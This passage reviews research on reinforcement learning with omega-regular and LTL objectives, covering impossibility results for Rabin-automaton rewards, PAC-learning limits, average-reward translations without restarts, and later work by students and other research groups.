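Hahn and colleagues had shown in 2018 that one way of deriving rewards from a Rabin automaton fails, which left open whether another would work. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that none works if the rewards depend only on the automaton's current move and on fixed parameters such as ζ. They required the rewards to rank strategies by their probability of success, up to an arbitrarily small error. This requirement is stricter than faithfulness, which only concerns the best strategies.

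The proof relies on the fact that, with discounted or average rewards, some memoryless strategy always earns the most. Reversing the sign of every reward shows that some memoryless strategy also earns the least. If rewards ranked strategies correctly, the strategy that earns the most would be the most likely to meet the specification, and the one that earns the least would be the most likely to violate it. Both the specification and its complement would then have optimal memoryless strategies. However, the complements of Rabin conditions do not always have such strategies, even though Rabin conditions themselves do.

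For example, suppose a robot keeps returning to a junction with a room on either side, and it must eventually stop visiting at least one of the rooms. This is a Rabin condition, and the robot can satisfy it without memory by always turning left. To violate it, the robot has to keep visiting both rooms, which it cannot do if it always makes the same choice at the junction.

The robot could toss a coin at the junction instead, but this leads to another contradiction. Always turning left and always turning right both succeed for certain, so both must earn the maximum reward. With discounted or average rewards, a random mixture of two best choices also earns the maximum. But a robot that tosses a coin at every visit enters both rooms infinitely often with probability one, and therefore fails.

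Despite this result, reinforcement learning can handle every omega-regular objective, because each one has a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton. A Rabin automaton can also be converted into a parity automaton, which ranks its states by priority and does allow suitable rewards, but the number of states may grow factorially. Automata with several accepting sets have the same problem as Rabin automata. The method of Hasanbeig and colleagues supplies the missing memory by keeping a list of the sets still to visit.

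Another limit is that ζ depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur and colleagues, calls this the main drawback of the construction. The paper also shows that ordinary discounted rewards have a similar weakness, even when the agent only has to reach a goal. For any fixed reward rule and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the route that is certain to reach the goal so slow that a faster but riskier route earns more.

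Alur and colleagues left open whether average rewards could express all LTL objectives without depending on these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that they can if the reward rule has a finite memory of past events, but that in general they cannot if it has no memory.

An agent may need infinite memory to meet a specification while earning as much reward as possible. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, from 2025, studies how to maximize average reward among the strategies most likely to meet a specification. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives none, but the agent must visit the second state infinitely often. With finite memory, it visits that state with some frequency f above zero and earns at most 1 − f per step on average. It can earn an average of 1 by waiting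 longer and longer between visits, but this requires counting without limit. The paper's method learns a finite-memory strategy as close to optimal as desired, then converts it into an optimal one with infinite memory.

### How many samples are enough?

A more serious objection is that no fixed amount of experience may be enough. A PAC guarantee means that after N samples, the learned strategy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

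Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula. It is possible for "stay in the goal for two steps" but not for "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the trap". The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state. Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower version, for safety requirements, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*.

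An example with two states shows the difficulty. A robot starts in a safe state and must never enter the other state, a trap. It has two buttons, one that always keeps it safe and one that sends it to the trap once in a million presses on average, but it does not know which is which. Pressing the safe button forever succeeds with probability one, while pressing the risky button forever, or alternating between the two forever, fails with probability one. After 1,000 presses, the chance that the robot has entered the trap even once is at most 0.1%, so it can usually only guess which button is safe. Ten million presses of each button would almost certainly reveal which one is risky. But for any number of presses fixed in advance, the risk could be small enough to go unnoticed.

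The ζ construction still favours the safe button, but only barely. At ζ = 0.99, always pressing the safe button scores 1 and always pressing the risky one scores about 0.9999. An error of over 0.0001 in the learner's estimates could therefore lead it to choose certain failure over certain success. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that no step-by-step translation into discounted rewards can ensure, in every MDP, that strategies close enough to the highest reward are also close to the highest probability of success.

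Yang and colleagues classify the ζ construction as a method that changes the problem, because its objective matches LTL only in a limit that no learner reaches. This is a little harsh, since the 2018 theorem guarantees that some ζ below 1 is high enough, but they are right that the learner cannot tell which value is.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi responded in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) with an algorithm that relies on an added assumption, a bound on the *ε-recurrence time*. This is roughly how long it takes before finite runs show, with high probability, the behaviour that recurs in infinite ones. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in this time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

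In the example with two buttons, the risky button takes about 2.3 million presses to reach the trap with 90% probability, so the recurrence time would be in the millions. The impossibility result still holds, because a bound on this time is indirect information about the transition probabilities. Other methods with guarantees require the user to supply the smallest nonzero transition probability instead. If the user's bound on the recurrence time is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. The experiments suggest that the theoretical bound on the number of samples is higher than necessary.

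The same three researchers also worked on a different solution that changes the objective. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues studied a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. "Always safe" is worth 1 if the robot never leaves the safe state, and 1 − λⁿ if it first leaves at step n. At λ = 0.99, always pressing the risky button is worth about 0.9999 on average.

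This is about the same score as under the ζ construction, but here the score is the objective itself, so choosing the risky button is only a tiny mistake. PAC learning is therefore possible without knowing the transition probabilities. However, a strategy can count as nearly perfect even though it is certain to fail eventually, which is hard to accept if a single failure would be catastrophic.

Discounted LTL can also make the best strategy more complicated. For example, the two halves of the formula "p always holds, and p eventually fails" conflict. With a single discount factor λ, the best compromise is to let p fail after about 69 steps when λ = 0.99 and about 693 when λ = 0.999, so the agent has to count that far. With several different discount factors, the best strategy may need infinite memory. Alur and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can find optimal strategies in that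 case, even when the transition probabilities are known.

A learner can still succeed eventually without an extra assumption or a different objective. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* includes an algorithm for average rewards that provably converges when the transition probabilities are unknown, which makes all omega-regular objectives learnable in the limit. But the user cannot know in advance how much training will be enough.

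## How have students and other research groups carried the work on?

### Students and fellows

Perez is the only one of the six who trained as a researcher by working on the joint papers. According to the University of Colorado Boulder page for Trivedi's research group, Perez started as an undergraduate in 2018 and finished a doctorate under Trivedi in 2025 with the thesis *Formal Languages and Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. Perez then founded the company Jazzberry and is its chief executive.

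Taylor Dohmen completed a doctorate in 2024, with Trivedi as adviser and Somenzi on the committee. A set of strings is called regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. Dohmen (2024), in *Regular Transformations in Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regularity should also cover transformations, which turn one string into another. The joint papers use an automaton to describe the task and an ordinary finite MDP for the environment. Dohmen also uses automata to describe the environment, which can then have infinitely many states.

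For example, suppose a row of computers passes a token from left to right. The string 1000 means that the first of four computers has the token. The regular expression 100* covers every row of two or more computers in which the first one has it. A *transducer*, a finite automaton that writes symbols as it reads, can pass the token on by changing the leading 10 to 01, which turns 100* into 010*. In what Dohmen calls a regular MDP, each state is a set of strings, such as 100*, and each action is a transducer, so the agent can learn about rows of every length at once.

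There are infinitely many such sets, so the agent cannot keep a table of values for them. Instead, a graph neural network takes the current set's automaton as input and estimates the set's value. Dohmen tested this on problems including token passing and a tangram puzzle. In a regular MDP, a transducer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, which limits what any algorithm can decide about regular MDPs in general.

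This part of the thesis comes from "Regular Reinforcement Learning", a paper Dohmen wrote with Trivedi and others. It won a distinguished paper award at the verification conference CAV in 2024, according to Trivedi's CV. Another part, further from the group's work, studies rewards that lose value with age, like the cars at a used-car dealership, and shows that the best strategy for them can require unlimited memory.

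Two other students apply reinforcement learning to new settings. John Komp's doctoral thesis, also from 2024, uses formal methods and safe reinforcement learning to improve pacemaker therapy, a subject close to that of Trivedi's visiting fellowship with Schewe. Komp has stayed in the group as a postdoctoral researcher. Amin Falah, a doctoral student since 2023, works on continuous-time MDPs, in which the time the agent spends in each state is also random. In 2023, Falah, Guha and Trivedi published a method that turns omega-regular objectives into discounted rewards for these models, using automata much as the earlier papers did.

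Most of Trivedi's students have worked on other subjects. Of the eight former doctoral students on the group's page, only Perez, Dohmen and Komp have reinforcement learning in their thesis titles. The others wrote about topics such as side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from a program's running time or similar clues. Vishnu Murali, a borderline case, wrote a master's thesis on omega-regular properties and then a doctoral thesis on proofs of safety.

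In Liverpool, Yong Li continued the work as a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellow with Schewe from October 2022 to October 2024, a role Hahn had held earlier. Li's project was on reinforcement learning for finite horizons (tasks with a limited number of steps). Li is now at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and still publishes with Schewe. Schewe's page lists four other Marie Curie fellows since 2020, but judging by the titles, their projects were about infinite games and related theory.

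### Learning without restarts

The three Boulder members of the group also formed a second team with Milad Kazemi and Sadegh Soudjani, then at Newcastle University, and Alvaro Velasquez, then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They wanted to remove a practical limitation of the earlier method. In its experiments, the agent learned in episodes, and the program regularly reset it to its starting point. Such resets are easy in a simulation but often impossible for a robot or an industrial plant that has to learn while it runs.

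In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) let the agent learn in a single uninterrupted run. They replaced discounted rewards with the long-run average reward per step, which does not depend on the rewards in any finite initial period.

Their method requires the MDP to be *communicating*, which means the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It also requires the specification to be an *absolute liveness* property, which means that adding any finite stretch of behaviour to the start of an acceptable sequence gives another acceptable sequence. "Eventually stay in the goal forever" qualifies, but "never enter the trap" does not, because a single visit to the trap violates it. The method therefore cannot handle the robot's original task, which included both. Any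 satisfiable specification can be weakened to "from some point on, behave acceptably", which qualifies, but the robot could then enter the trap a few times first.

The agent earns one point for each accepting transition. In the group's earlier example, such rewards favoured the gamble over the steady strategy. This cannot happen in a communicating MDP, because the agent can always go back and try again. If it can meet an absolute liveness specification at all, it can do so with probability one.

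But a mistake in the automaton can still be permanent. For example, the automaton for "eventually a forever, or eventually not-a forever" guesses which of the two will happen, and a wrong guess can't be undone, even if the robot's moves can. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state. A few resets do no harm, because no finite beginning affects whether the specification is satisfied. Each reset carries a penalty to discourage endless resetting.

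The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever gives a negative average. If every memoryless strategy in the product that keeps resetting does so at least once per 100 steps on average, a penalty of more than 100 points outweighs anything the agent could earn between resets. However, this frequency depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown during learning, so choosing the penalty is much like choosing ζ.

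A longer version appeared in a journal in March 2026 as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. It compares the method with the ζ construction and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues on ten benchmarks. For the test without restarts, the team trained each method on each benchmark with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. The new method succeeded with at least one combination on every benchmark, while on many benchmarks neither older method succeeded with any. This is a fair test of learning without restarts, but neither older method was designed for that setting.

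When the older methods could restart, the difference mostly disappeared. The new method, still without restarts, was the fastest on three benchmarks. On a small frozen lake it took about 1 second, compared with 20 for the ζ construction and 10 for Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme. On a grid with two agents it took about 16 seconds, while the other two each took less than 4. The team tuned all the settings by hand.

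The journal version also covers some MDPs that are not communicating, as long as the agent eventually leaves the problematic states for good whatever it does. But the specification must then be a fairness property, such as "visit the goal again and again", which stays true when a finite beginning is added to or removed from the run.

It also adds a method for combining a specification with ordinary rewards. Most of the time, the agent collects reward. At each step, there is a small probability β that it starts receiving a penalty, which repeats at every step until it takes an accepting transition. A smaller β leaves more time for collecting reward. To reach a perfect strategy, the agent keeps what it has learned and lets β shrink towards zero as it runs, so the penalty periods keep occurring, but less and less often.

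### A more general translation

In the 2024 paper *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Xuan-Bach Le and four colleagues in Singapore and Tel Aviv removed both requirements. They gave the reward rule a memory, which made average rewards work for every omega-regular objective and every finite MDP.

Their rule keeps a map of every transition the agent has seen in the product MDP. It uses the map to find accepting regions where the agent could stay forever by taking one prescribed action in each state. The agent earns one point per step while it follows the prescribed actions in such a region. If it departs from them, it earns nothing until it discovers a new transition, because that may change the map. In the long run, the agent averages 1 point per step if it settles in an accepting region and follows the prescribed actions there, and 0 otherwise.

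The user does not have to choose a penalty or a value for ζ. Unlike the ζ construction, the rule also tolerates small errors. A strategy within 0.01 of the best average reward is within 0.01 of the best probability of success.

The main drawback is the amount of memory needed. Each possible transition is either on the map or not, so a product with only 50 of them has 2⁵⁰ possible maps, more than a quadrillion. If the user knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the rule needs hardly more states than the Rabin automaton for the specification. Le and colleagues suspect nobody can do better than this. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how well the general version would work in practice.

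To learn from these rewards, they solve a series of ordinary discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and the learner looks for a strategy within 1/k of the best one, failing with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every strategy the learner produces is optimal for the average reward.

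| | Kazemi and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Absolute liveness only | All omega-regular objectives |
| Environment | Communicating MDPs (the 2026 version adds some others) | All finite MDPs |
| Training | One uninterrupted run | Repeated use of a simulator |
| Unknown quantity to set | Size of the reset penalty | None |
| Memory for the rewards | State of the automaton | Automaton state and all transitions seen so far |
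| Experiments | Yes | No |

Kazemi and colleagues say their translation was the first from omega-regular objectives to average rewards with formal guarantees, which is true if one allows for the restrictions. Le and colleagues say theirs was the first to preserve the best strategies. They use a stricter definition from Alur and colleagues, under which the translation must not depend on the transition probabilities. The reset penalty does depend on them, so their claim is also correct.

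The general result does not seem to build on the restricted one. Le and colleagues set out to answer a question that Alur and colleagues had left open, and they do not cite the 2022 translation. The 2026 journal version does acknowledge that Le and colleagues answered the question.

### Good-for-MDPs automata in planning

Research on planning, where the transition probabilities are known, has used the group's own concepts more directly. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of states in good-for-MDPs automata. Smaller automata help because the product MDP can have as many states as the MDP's state count times the automaton's.

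Weinhuber and colleagues first convert the automaton into one that makes its guesses at random and accepts every sequence with probability either 0 or 1. Take the requirement "a infinitely often or b infinitely often". An automaton could guess before each step whether the next letter will be a or b, and accept whenever it is right. If either letter appears infinitely often, random guesses will be right infinitely often with probability 1. The agent then doesn't have to make the automaton's choices, so it has fewer actions to consider. Weinhuber and colleagues are the first to show that such automata can serve as good-for-MDPs automata. The conversion also lets them shrink automata using existing methods developed for games against an opponent.

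They also give a direct construction for tasks the agent must complete repeatedly, such as visiting one room and then another. For a formula of length n, the automaton's size grows at worst roughly like 2ⁿ, while general constructions can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. They report large reductions on formulas from more than eight published sources.

The paper, accepted for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, shows that the idea has attracted new collaborators, since Weinhuber and De Giacomo, who are at Oxford, are new to this line of work. It isn't evidence of independent uptake, because Schewe and Li also wrote it, along with Qiyi Tang, who works with Schewe in Liverpool on automata whose choices can be resolved from the past alone.

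The name can also make the idea seem more widespread than it is. Weinhuber and colleagues correctly write that all state-of-the-art systems translate LTL into good-for-MDPs automata, but many of these systems use limit-deterministic constructions from 2015 and 2016, several years before the group defined the wider class. A program can therefore use a good-for-MDPs automaton without drawing on the 2019 paper.

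### What other groups cite

Other researchers have not always taken account of the group's corrections of earlier work. The grid example in its first paper shows that the reward method of Sadigh and colleagues can fail even with a high discount factor. In 2024, Le and colleagues still listed this method among several that they say can preserve the best strategies with a suitable discount factor. They cite the group's first paper only for the point that discounted rewards cannot capture tasks with an infinite horizon.

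Le and colleagues also describe a scheme that discounts the future only when the agent earns a reward, and they attribute it to a 2023 paper by Voloshin, Verma and Yue. The group had published the same idea in 2020. One survey of related work is weak evidence, but Le and colleagues are specialists who knew at least two of the group's papers.

The other researchers who have engaged most closely with the ζ construction have criticised it. Yang and colleagues and Alur and colleagues both discussed it when they proved limits on learning from LTL. Only Yang and colleagues were clearly outside the collaboration, since Alur had written with Trivedi and Wojtczak in 2012 and later worked with Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi on discounted LTL.

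Much recent work is about training one agent for many specifications, a problem that the joint papers did not address. In the group's method, the strategy depends on the states of one particular automaton, so a new specification requires new training. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) train an agent on short sequences of things to reach and things to avoid. When the user supplies a new formula, the program translates it into a limit-deterministic automaton, searches for an accepting path and gives the agent the corresponding sequence. The agent can then attempt the new task without further training.

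PlatoLTL also deals with the rarity of rewards, a weakness it shares with the group's method. It adds hints based on rough measures of progress, such as the distance between a robot's gripper and the object it should pick up. The hints reward the agent when the measure improves and penalize it when the measure gets worse, without changing which strategy is best. In simulations of a robot arm picking up and placing cubes, success rates rose from almost zero to between 76% and 97%. The hints made little difference in two simpler environments.

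These settings are much harder than the grids and small protocols in the joint papers, but the methods used in them also rely on limit-deterministic automata. Cloete and colleagues credit these automata to Sickert and colleagues (2016), as does *DeepLTL* (2024), an earlier multi-task method. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses them too. Cloete and colleagues cite the group's first paper twice, once in a list of single-task methods and once for the fact that an agent in the product MDP needs no further memory. Both times, they cite Bozkurt and colleagues alongside it.

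This citation gives background and doesn't show that PlatoLTL builds on the group's rewards. The sample is also slightly biased, because PlatoLTL and *DeepLTL* both come from Oxford and share an author, Alessandro Abate, who helped develop the rival method of 2018. Still, it is natural to credit Sickert and colleagues, because they showed how to translate LTL directly into these automata. Hahn and Schewe had proposed using such automata for MDPs a year earlier, in the 2015 paper from which the group later took its translation.
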